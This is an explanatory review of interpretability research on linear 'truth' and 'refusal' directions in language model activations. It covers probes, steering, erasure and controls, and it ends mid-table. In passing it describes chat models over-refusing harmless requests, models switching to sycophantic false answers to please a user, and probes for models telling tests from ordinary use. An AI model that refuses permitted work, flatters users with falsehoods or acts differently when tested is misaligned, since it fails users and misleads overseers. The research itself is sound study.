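# Linear representations of truth and refusal in language models, and how far they generalise

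## Background: activations, directions and what generalising means

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Many researchers think that some concepts correspond to directions in these numbers, so that shifting a list along a direction makes the concept more or less strongly present. Truth and refusal have drawn particular attention. Truth here has the plain sense in which "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and refusal means a chatbot declining a request.

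A reliable truth direction would help people detect when a model produces text that its activations represent as false. A refusal direction would help them understand what safety training changes inside a model. Researchers disagree about how well a direction found on one kind of text works on another.

### How a transformer processes text

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. After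 the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one token, after layer *l*:

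residual stream = starting vector + everything that the attention blocks and feed-forward networks of layers 1 to *l* have added

An activation here is the state of the residual stream, the model's running total, for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, each activation has 8,192 entries. An individual entry need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. This is one reason to look for directions, which may combine thousands of entries, rather than inspect the entries one at a time.

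In these models, each block contains several attention heads, which can use information only from the current token and earlier ones. In the sentence "The city of Paris is in France.", the activation at "Paris" cannot depend on whether the sentence is true, because "France" comes later. At the full stop, every layer can use information from the whole sentence. If a single activation holds the statement's truth value, it must therefore be at or near the end.

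The architecture allows a model to summarise a statement in the activations at its end, but does not guarantee that it will. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a summary by running two prompts that differed in one word, copying activations from one run into the other, and checking which copies changed whether the model judged the statement true or false. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 (2023), the positions that mattered included the end of the statement and its punctuation. In the 70-billion-parameter version, this pattern appeared only for some kinds of statement. A researcher's choice of where to take activations can therefore affect the result.

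For refusal, the difference between base models and chat models matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. A chat model (many developers write "instruct model") is a base model trained further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Chat models take their input in a template that places fixed markers around the user's message. The markers after the message too come late enough to carry information about the whole request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, take their activations from these markers, where the model is about to begin its reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compare activations at the last marker with those at the last token of the request.

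This work requires access to a model's activations, so nearly all of it uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, even in papers published later.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that people were using the phrase for at least three different ideas. They define a concept as anything about a text that can vary while the rest stays the same, such as whether it is in English or French, or about a man or a woman.

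On the subspace reading, the differences between matched pairs all point the same way. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". On the measurement reading, an observer can read the concept's value from an activation using a linear probe, a very simple classifier. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results (a dot product), and the total indicates the value. The weights form a vector, so a probe is also a direction. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

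For this topic the important gap is between measuring and intervening. Anyone can read the coming weather off a barometer, but pushing the needle does not bring rain. In the same way, a probe may pick up a trace of truth that plays no part in producing the model's answer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call these two claims formation and use, and complain that the literature often runs them together. They give each a definition strict enough to fail:

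- Formation: some linear function of the activation predicts the concept with an average error below a stated tolerance.
- Use: a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

Park and colleagues prove a connection between the different readings. The proof uses a special way of measuring angles between vectors, under which concepts that can vary independently lie at right angles. But as Lee and colleagues stress, the result covers only the last layer, just before the model converts its vector into next-token probabilities. Experiments on truth and refusal mostly take directions from earlier layers. No theorem shows that a direction that can be used to read a concept in those layers can also be used to change it, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

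In the strong form of the hypothesis, every concept a network uses corresponds to a direction. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. In the weak form, only some concepts correspond to directions. This is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that any counterexample was not one of those concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues propose limiting each claim to one concept, in one model, at one location, on one dataset. By that standard, the claim that "language models represent truth linearly" would need a specified model, location and dataset before anyone could test it.

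A probe's accuracy can also depend on how the data are labelled. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%. A probe may therefore fail because the model lacks the information, or because the labels don't match how the model represents it.

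### What counts as truth, and what counts as refusal

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" narrowly, to mean the factuality of a declarative statement, and they choose statements that are simple, uncontroversial and very likely within the model's knowledge. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and its negation, "The city of Paris is not in France", is false. The two also differ in polarity, because one is affirmative and the other is negated. Polarity is separate from truth, because many negated statements are true.

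This definition excludes several related ideas. If someone asks which country Paris is in and the model replies "France", the answer is correct, but Marks and Tegmark do not treat the question and answer together as a statement with a truth value. If someone tells the model to answer incorrectly and it replies that Paris is in Egypt, it has followed the instruction and said something false. Honesty is also different, because it depends on whether speakers say what they believe, so an honest speaker can be wrong.

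To study honesty in a model, researchers need a proxy for what the model "takes to be true". In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. The label therefore depends on the model's earlier answer, not on which answer is correct.

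Ying and colleagues use "truth" more broadly than Marks and Tegmark do, with datasets that include statements that are true by definition, by logic or within a work of fiction, and even descriptions of conduct that people generally regard as ethical. Papers may disagree about whether "truth" has one direction partly because they define the word differently. Marks and Tegmark's narrower definition relies on uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that nobody can use such statements to separate "true" from "widely believed".

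Refusal is easier to define because it is behaviour: the model declines to do what the user asks. Arditi and colleagues detect it by searching the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is fast and works well on formulaic refusals, but it wrongly counts replies that apologise and then help, and it misses replies that change the subject without using a stock phrase. The search also can't tell whether a reply is harmful, so Arditi and colleagues use a separate model to judge that.

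Judging a request harmful is different from refusing it. A chat model may refuse a harmless request that contains a violent word, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a bedroom. Researchers call this over-refusal. Models also sometimes answer harmful requests. To test a model's judgement without relying on whether it refuses, Zhao and colleagues append a question about whether the request could cause harm. A model that treats the request as harmless should answer "No".

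A harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whatever the model does with them. A refusal direction separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers, and altering it changes whether the model refuses. Chat models refuse most openly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction found by comparing those two groups could be either kind or a mixture. To distinguish them, a study needs requests where harmfulness and refusal don't match, such as the one about the bedroom lights.

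### Three grades of generalisation

A paper's claim that a direction generalises may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Generalising most often means that a probe classifies new data correctly. In a transfer test, the researcher fits a probe on one dataset, such as affirmative statements about cities, and applies it without refitting to data of another kind, such as negated statements or translations of Spanish words. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Ten true statements and ten false ones make a hundred true-false pairs, and if the true statement scores higher in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and Ying and colleagues describe probes at about 0.55 as failing almost entirely.

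Unlike accuracy, the AUROC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false". Raising every score on the new data by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged, but may sharply reduce accuracy at the old cut-off.

AUROC values below 0.5 are also informative. At 0, the probe scores every false statement above every true one, so its scores follow a systematic pattern with the wrong sign. For example, a probe that measures how closely a city and a country are associated would look like a truth probe on affirmative statements. But it would also score "The city of Paris is not in France" above most true negations, so its AUROC on negated statements would fall towards 0.

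A stricter test is to fit one direction on each dataset and measure how closely the directions align. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest value may be far from what chance would produce. But activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most, and differences along the low-variance directions can make two probes look unrelated even when they would classify the same data in the same way. Ying and colleagues therefore prefer Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to the directions in which the data vary more.

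In the remaining grade, a direction found on one dataset changes the model's behaviour on another. Marks and Tegmark, for example, end a prompt with a statement and the words "This statement is:", shift the activations at the end of the statement along a direction found on a different dataset, and record how the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" change. For refusal, the equivalent is to add a direction to the activations while the model processes the question about the bedroom lights and see whether it now declines to help. Researchers call this activation addition.

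Of the three results, only a change in behaviour bears directly on use, in Lee and colleagues' sense. But a hard enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model's output, so the test is meaningful only if the intended behaviour changes and the rest stays intact. For this reason, when Arditi and colleagues choose among candidate directions, they also check how much each one alters the model's other behaviour.

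## How a direction is found and tested

To find a direction, a researcher runs a model on a set of texts, picks one layer and one token, and saves the activation there for each text. The texts might be half true statements and half false ones, or half harmful requests and half harmless ones. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researcher looks for a vector that separates the two groups.

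### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest method is the difference in means. Write μ⁺ for the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ for the average of the false ones. The direction is

r = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This method requires only one subtraction and no tuning. Marks and Tegmark use it to find truth directions, and Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to harmful and harmless requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) repeats the calculation at every layer and at the tokens that end the instruction, which produces many candidate vectors to choose from.

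Logistic regression searches for the weights that classify the examples best. Given weights w and a constant b, it assigns each activation x a probability of being true:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false statements near 0, and the trained weight vector w is the direction.

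Marks and Tegmark argue that the two methods can find different directions even on well-balanced data. Suppose the activations also encode a second feature, unrelated to truth, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will then find a direction tilted away from the truth direction, because this avoids interference from the second feature.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why. Suppose truth lies along t = (1, 0), so that a true statement contributes +t and a false one −t. Suppose the second feature lies along f = (1, 1), and each statement contains an amount c of it, between −3 and 3. A true statement then has the activation (1 + c, c) and a false one (−1 + c, c). The c cancels out in the averages, so the difference in means is (2, 0), which lies exactly along t. But it is a poor classifier because it uses only the first entry, where c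 often outweighs the 1. Logistic regression finds (1, −1) instead. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes c and leaves +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so this direction classifies perfectly even though it is 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

The tilt helps with classification, but it matters more for changing the model's behaviour. Because (1, −1) equals 2t − f, adding it to an activation makes the statement "truer" but also subtracts one unit of the unrelated feature.

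Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method from statistics, connects the two. It multiplies the difference in means by an inverse covariance matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ describes how much the activations vary around their own group's average, and which entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. In the example, with a little random noise added so that Σ has an inverse, the multiplication turns (2, 0) into very nearly a multiple of (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis give the same direction when the data are unlimited and both groups have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance. In their experiments, they apply this correction only when they test on the same kind of data they used to find the direction.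 They use the plain difference in means on other datasets, because the covariance may differ there.

Their argument depends on the second feature being unrelated to truth. If the true statements in a dataset also have more of f on average, then c no longer cancels and the difference in means will contain some of f. Researchers can guard against this by balancing the data, for example by including negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, go further and fit two directions at once. They approximate the activation of each statement in dataset i as

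x ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μᵢ is the dataset's average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Ordinary least squares then finds the vectors t_G and t_P that fit best. The part of the truth signal that stays the same under negation goes into t_G, and the part that reverses goes into t_P. The method can separate out polarity because the researchers labelled it. It offers no protection against a confounding feature that nobody thought to label.

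### Finding a direction without labels

People supply the labels, and they may not know the answers to the questions they most want to ask a model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the logical rule that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

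The method starts from yes–no questions. Each question becomes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", with activations x⁺ and x⁻. One obvious difference between the two is the final word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe p, of the same form as in logistic regression, to make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

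- Consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- Confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so on its own it would allow a useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero, so it penalises that probe by 0.25. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05.

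Neither loss determines which end of the direction means "true". To evaluate the method, Burns and colleagues score each test set both ways and keep the better result. Averaged over five models from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

The main objection is that many properties besides truth satisfy the same conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. For any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it is longer than ten words, a probe can output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both losses are then exactly zero, although the probe's output depends only on that property and not on the correct answer.

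The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, 50%, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

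CCS seems to find whatever differs most within the contrast pairs after the averages are subtracted. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this need not be knowledge. Burns and colleagues' own results fit this reading. They also tried the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, which uses no logical constraint, and it scored 70.1%, nearly as high as CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs.

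### Testing what a direction can classify

A linear probe's score on its own training data is almost uninformative, because with 8,192 weights to adjust, the probe can nearly always fit any labelling of a few hundred points, including a random one. Marks and Tegmark, whose set of Spanish translations has only 354 statements, therefore train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%.

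A probe that scores well on held-out data has found a pattern that extends to new examples of the same kind. The pattern may still be something other than truth, because held-out statements about cities have the same template and subject as the ones in training. Bürger and colleagues use a harder test, training the probe on all topics but one and testing it on that topic's affirmative and negated statements.

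The transfer matrix extends this to every pair of datasets. The researcher trains a probe on each dataset and tests it on all of them, then puts the scores in a grid with one row per training set and one column per test set. The diagonal holds the scores for training and testing on the same dataset. A low score off the diagonal is evidence against the direction only if the model can do the task, so each column needs its own ceiling. Marks and Tegmark get this ceiling by fitting logistic regression directly on the test set.

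Burns and colleagues made such a grid for their ten datasets. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They took this as evidence that the models represent truth independently of the task. But they kept the better of the two labellings for each test set, so a perfectly reversed direction would have counted as perfect transfer. A grid of AUROC values with the sign fixed in advance would reveal such a reversal.

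A probe can also transfer well because it tracks a confounding feature that correlates with truth in both datasets. Transfer tests are therefore most informative when researchers choose datasets with different likely confounds.

Cosine similarity compares two directions directly, without a classification task. Two estimates of the same direction from limited data will differ somewhat, so the cosine between such estimates is also needed as a ceiling. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured this ceiling for a different concept, evaluation awareness, which is whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Noël placed identical task texts in prompts that announced either a test or an ordinary conversation, and took the difference in mean activations as the direction. Across ten small open-weight models, directions from separate halves of the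 texts had a cosine of 0.9995 when the prompts used the same wording. When the prompts expressed the same idea in different words, the cosine fell to 0.37, which is still far above chance but shows that most of the direction found in one of these experiments came from the wording.

Two directions can also have a low cosine because different methods found them. In the invented example above, difference in means and logistic regression find directions with a cosine of only 0.71 from the same data. Comparisons across datasets should therefore use the same method, or a measure such as Mahalanobis cosine similarity that accounts for how the data vary.

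### Testing what a direction can change

To learn whether the model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to alter activations while the model runs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the most general technique, which overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on another input. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The same model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one token and layer with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now favours "Paris", that activation held enough information to change the answer.

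Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment of this kind to find where LLaMA-2 summarises a statement. The false statement was "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and the true version replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto". In the 13-billion-parameter model, patches had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the final position, where the model is about to answer. The activations at the name probably encode which city it is, and those at the final position probably encode the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement.

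Patching is good for locating information, but it can't show that a single direction carries that information, because patching replaces the whole activation at once. The results also depend on how the researcher changes the input and measures the output, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends repeating the experiment with other metrics, prompts and random seeds.

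Activation addition tests one direction at a time. The researcher replaces x with

x′ = x + αr

and lets the model carry on from there. The number α sets how hard to push, and comparisons between directions need a common scale. Marks and Tegmark choose the scale so that, as measured by the probe, adding the vector turns the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference in means, that vector is simply μ⁺ − μ⁻.

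They report the outcome as a normalised indirect effect. For each statement they take the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and average this gap over all the false statements and over all the true ones. They then add the direction to the false statements' activations and measure the gap again:

effect = (gap for false statements after − gap for false statements before) / (gap for true statements − gap for false statements before)

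Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and that adding the direction raises the gap for false statements to 0.48. The intervention has moved the gap by 0.48 − (−0.6) = 1.08, and the original difference between the two groups was 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. The effect is 1.08 / 1.4 = 0.77, so the model has moved about three quarters of the way towards treating the false statements as true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. An effect above 1 means that the gap moved past the value for true statements, and a negative effect means that it moved in the wrong direction. To test the opposite change, from true to false, the researcher subtracts the direction and swaps the roles of the two groups.

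A large effect shows that moving activations along the direction can change the model's answer. It does not show that the direction represents truth, because a direction that only made the word "TRUE" more likely would also have a large effect. For comparison, Marks and Tegmark run the same intervention with a direction that separates likely text from unlikely text. A large effect also does not show that the model normally relies on the direction, since the added vector may push activations to values they never reach without it.

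To test whether a model needs a direction, researchers remove it. For any vector r of length 1, erasure by projection replaces x with

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). After the subtraction, every activation has a dot product of 0 with r, and nothing at right angles to r has changed. The formula works for any concept with a direction, whether truth, refusal or the language of the text. Later layers can add the component back, so a researcher who wants to keep it out has to repeat the subtraction at each layer.

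A concept can remain in an activation after a probe's direction is erased. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal case. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy with no loss. If the model was using the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still there. If it was using the second, its performance doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model didn't need y.

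Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. In one transformer, erasing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy on the task by almost a third, but a new probe fitted afterwards still scored 100%. Jiang therefore recommends fitting a new probe after every erasure, which takes little compute.

The result depends on which direction is erased. For (y, y), the difference in means points along (1, 1), so erasing it removes both copies. More generally, once the two groups have the same average, logistic regression on those data can do no better than give every example the same score, by a theorem of Belrose and colleagues that Marks and Tegmark restate. Jiang's warning therefore applies mainly to directions from fitted probes. But the theorem covers only linear probes on the data used to compute the averages, and on another topic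 the averages may still differ. Bürger and colleagues erased their two truth directions and could still train a probe to separate true from false statements about cities. Some researchers keep fitting and erasing directions until no linear probe succeeds. Removing that many directions can itself damage a model, so they need to compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

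### Controls

Random directions are the easiest control. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random vectors separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the real probes reached 0.7 or more. Interventions should also be compared with random vectors of equal length. This control may still be too weak, because activations hardly vary along most directions and erasing one of those directions removes very little. Jiang also uses random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the probe direction.

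To test the whole procedure, a researcher can shuffle the "true" and "false" labels on the training statements, fit a probe in the usual way and test it against the real labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether a model's medical answers are correct. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. A study that reports its best layer should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels, because picking the highest of many noisy scores raises the score expected by chance above 0.5.

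Noël applied this stricter standard to evaluation awareness and refusal, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept beat their shuffled-label floor by two standard deviations. For refusal, Noël used the harmful and harmless requests collected by Arditi and colleagues. A classifier given only which words each request contained separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high AUROC on those requests is weak evidence that a probe has found anything beyond vocabulary. The result is weaker evidence about refusal directions themselves, because the real probes already scored close to 1.0 and had little room to beat the floor, and because it doesn't show whether the directions change behaviour.

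A powerful probe can also learn a task by itself, and control tasks are a way to check for this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They call the difference between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could therefore have reached its accuracy on the real task largely by memorising words, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

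*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that random labels measure only the probe, since the activations may contain the information needed to learn those labels. High selectivity is also not enough to show that a probe has found truth, because a probe that measured only how closely a city and a country are associated would have high selectivity too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, which goes too far for truth.

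A better control for a suspected confound shuffles labels only among examples that have the same value of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would let it solve a task directly when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still outperformed the control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of truth could likewise shuffle labels only among statements with the same topic and polarity.

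Researchers also need a rule for choosing the layer and token. Bürger and colleagues pick the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest compared with the variance within each group, which is layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B. Marks and Tegmark use their patching results, and take activations at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, with statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy can be arbitrary when several layers tie. In one of Jiang's networks, probes at two layers were perfectly accurate, but erasing the probe's direction removed 12–14% of the model's above-chance accuracy at one layer and none at the other.

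Whatever rule is used to choose a direction, the final results should be reported on different data. With 32 layers and five token positions there are 160 candidate directions, and the best of them will look better than it is on the examples used to choose it. Researchers usually split the data into three parts, one to compute the candidates, one to choose among them and one for the final test. In a transfer experiment, the first two parts must come from the original dataset, because picking the layer that works best on the new dataset fits the direction to that dataset.

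## The case for one general truth direction

Some researchers make the strong claim that a capable language model has a single direction that separates true statements from false ones, whatever their topic or wording. They accept that many probes fail on new kinds of text, but attribute this to the probes' training data. They argue that a probe trained on one narrow kind of statement finds a mixture of the general direction and something specific to that kind, and that more varied training data would isolate the general direction.

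### Early probes and the word "not"

Burns and colleagues' unsupervised probes (2022) were early evidence that activations hold information about truth. The next year, Azaria and Mitchell ran OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2 7B on true and false statements about six topics and trained a supervised classifier on the activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, trained on five topics at a time and tested on the sixth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that it was 71% accurate, compared with 53% for asking a model directly with five examples in the prompt. The activations seemed to contain information about truth that the models' answers did not fully reflect.

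Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the same classifier failed on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues point out that Azaria and Mitchell had trained it only on affirmative ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the training data. According to Marks and Tegmark, Burns and colleagues' probes have similar trouble, especially in models that generate text one token at a time, as current chatbots do.

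This was a serious objection. Adding "not" to a sentence leaves the topic and nearly all the words unchanged, so a classifier that fails on negated statements is a poor candidate for a general truth detector. Anyone defending a general direction had to find one that works on negated statements and explain why the earlier classifiers did not find it.

### Transfer between unrelated topics

Marks and Tegmark suspected that messy data was part of the problem. They wrote new sets of statements, with large differences between sets. Each set has a single topic and a fixed template, so the statements within it differ in little besides whether they are true.

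| Set | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Eighty-eight is smaller than ninety-five. (true) | 1,980 |
| City statements joined by "and" | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 |
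| City statements joined by "or" | It is the case either that … or that … | 1,500 |

The city and translation sets also have negated versions. For testing, Marks and Tegmark added three messier collections from earlier work, the largest with almost 32,000 factual statements.

The datasets were designed to remove shortcuts. False city statements use each country about as often as true ones do, so a probe can't succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so both halves are true half the time.

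Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, true and false statements within a set separated clearly along the top two components. The directions that separated true from false often lined up across sets, but not always.

The representations of number comparisons changed most clearly with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, both sets of comparisons separated into true and false, but along opposite directions. In the 70-billion model, they separated along a common direction.

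One explanation for the reversal in the 13-billion model is that the direction encodes whether the first number is bigger. "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" is true and "Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four" is false, but the bigger number comes first in both. Such a direction would therefore point towards truth in one set and towards falsehood in the other. The common direction in the 70-billion model points towards truth in both sets, so it can't just encode whether the first number is bigger. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract concepts.

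The main evidence comes from transfer tests. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on cities alone, on cities with their negations, on "larger than" alone, and on "larger than" together with "smaller than". They built the probes with three methods: difference in means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. They then tested each probe on all the true/false datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified the Spanish translation statements with over 95% accuracy with all three methods.

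This transfer is hard to explain without some shared representation. The training data included no translations, and a sentence about whether sixty-one exceeds seventy-four differs in subject, vocabulary and template from one about the meaning of a Spanish word. A representation of merely probable text does not explain the transfer, since probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on such text did worse than chance on some datasets.

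Training on statements together with their opposites also improved transfer. For cities, most of the gain came on negated translations, so the probe may just have benefited from seeing the word "not". But adding "smaller than" to "larger than" also helped, although neither set looks much like the other datasets. Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. The first rises with truth in both training sets, while the second rises with truth in one set and falls with it in the other. A probe trained on one set can use either feature, but only the first is useful to a probe trained on both.

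The probes also transferred better in the larger models. Larger models are better at judging statements, but that alone doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on one topic will work on another. However, this trend comes from three models in one family, and it is reported mainly as average accuracy over many test sets, which can hide a poor result on one of them.

### Why a probe can fail on negated statements

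These experiments left two explanations open. A model might have one general truth direction, or it might have separate directions for affirmative and negated statements, with a probe trained on both settling somewhere between them. Bürger and colleagues tried to decide the matter with the two-direction model described earlier:

x ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

As before, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Subtracting the dataset average μᵢ from a statement's activation leaves τ(t_G + t_P) if the statement is affirmative and τ(t_G − t_P) if it is negated.

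A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell t_G from t_P, because the two always occur together with the same sign. It finds their sum, which Bürger and colleagues call the affirmative truth direction, t_A. Taking the dot product with t_A = t_G + t_P gives these scores:

- Affirmative statements: τ |t_G + t_P|²
- Negated statements: τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The score for affirmative statements always has the right sign. For negated statements, the sign depends on whether t_G or t_P is longer. If t_G is longer, the probe still classifies them correctly, though usually with a smaller margin. If the two are equally long, every negated statement scores zero, so the probe can't separate true from false. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

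To see this with invented numbers, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), so that t_A = (1, 2).

| Statement | τ | p | x − μᵢ | Score along t_A | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Egypt. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Egypt. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
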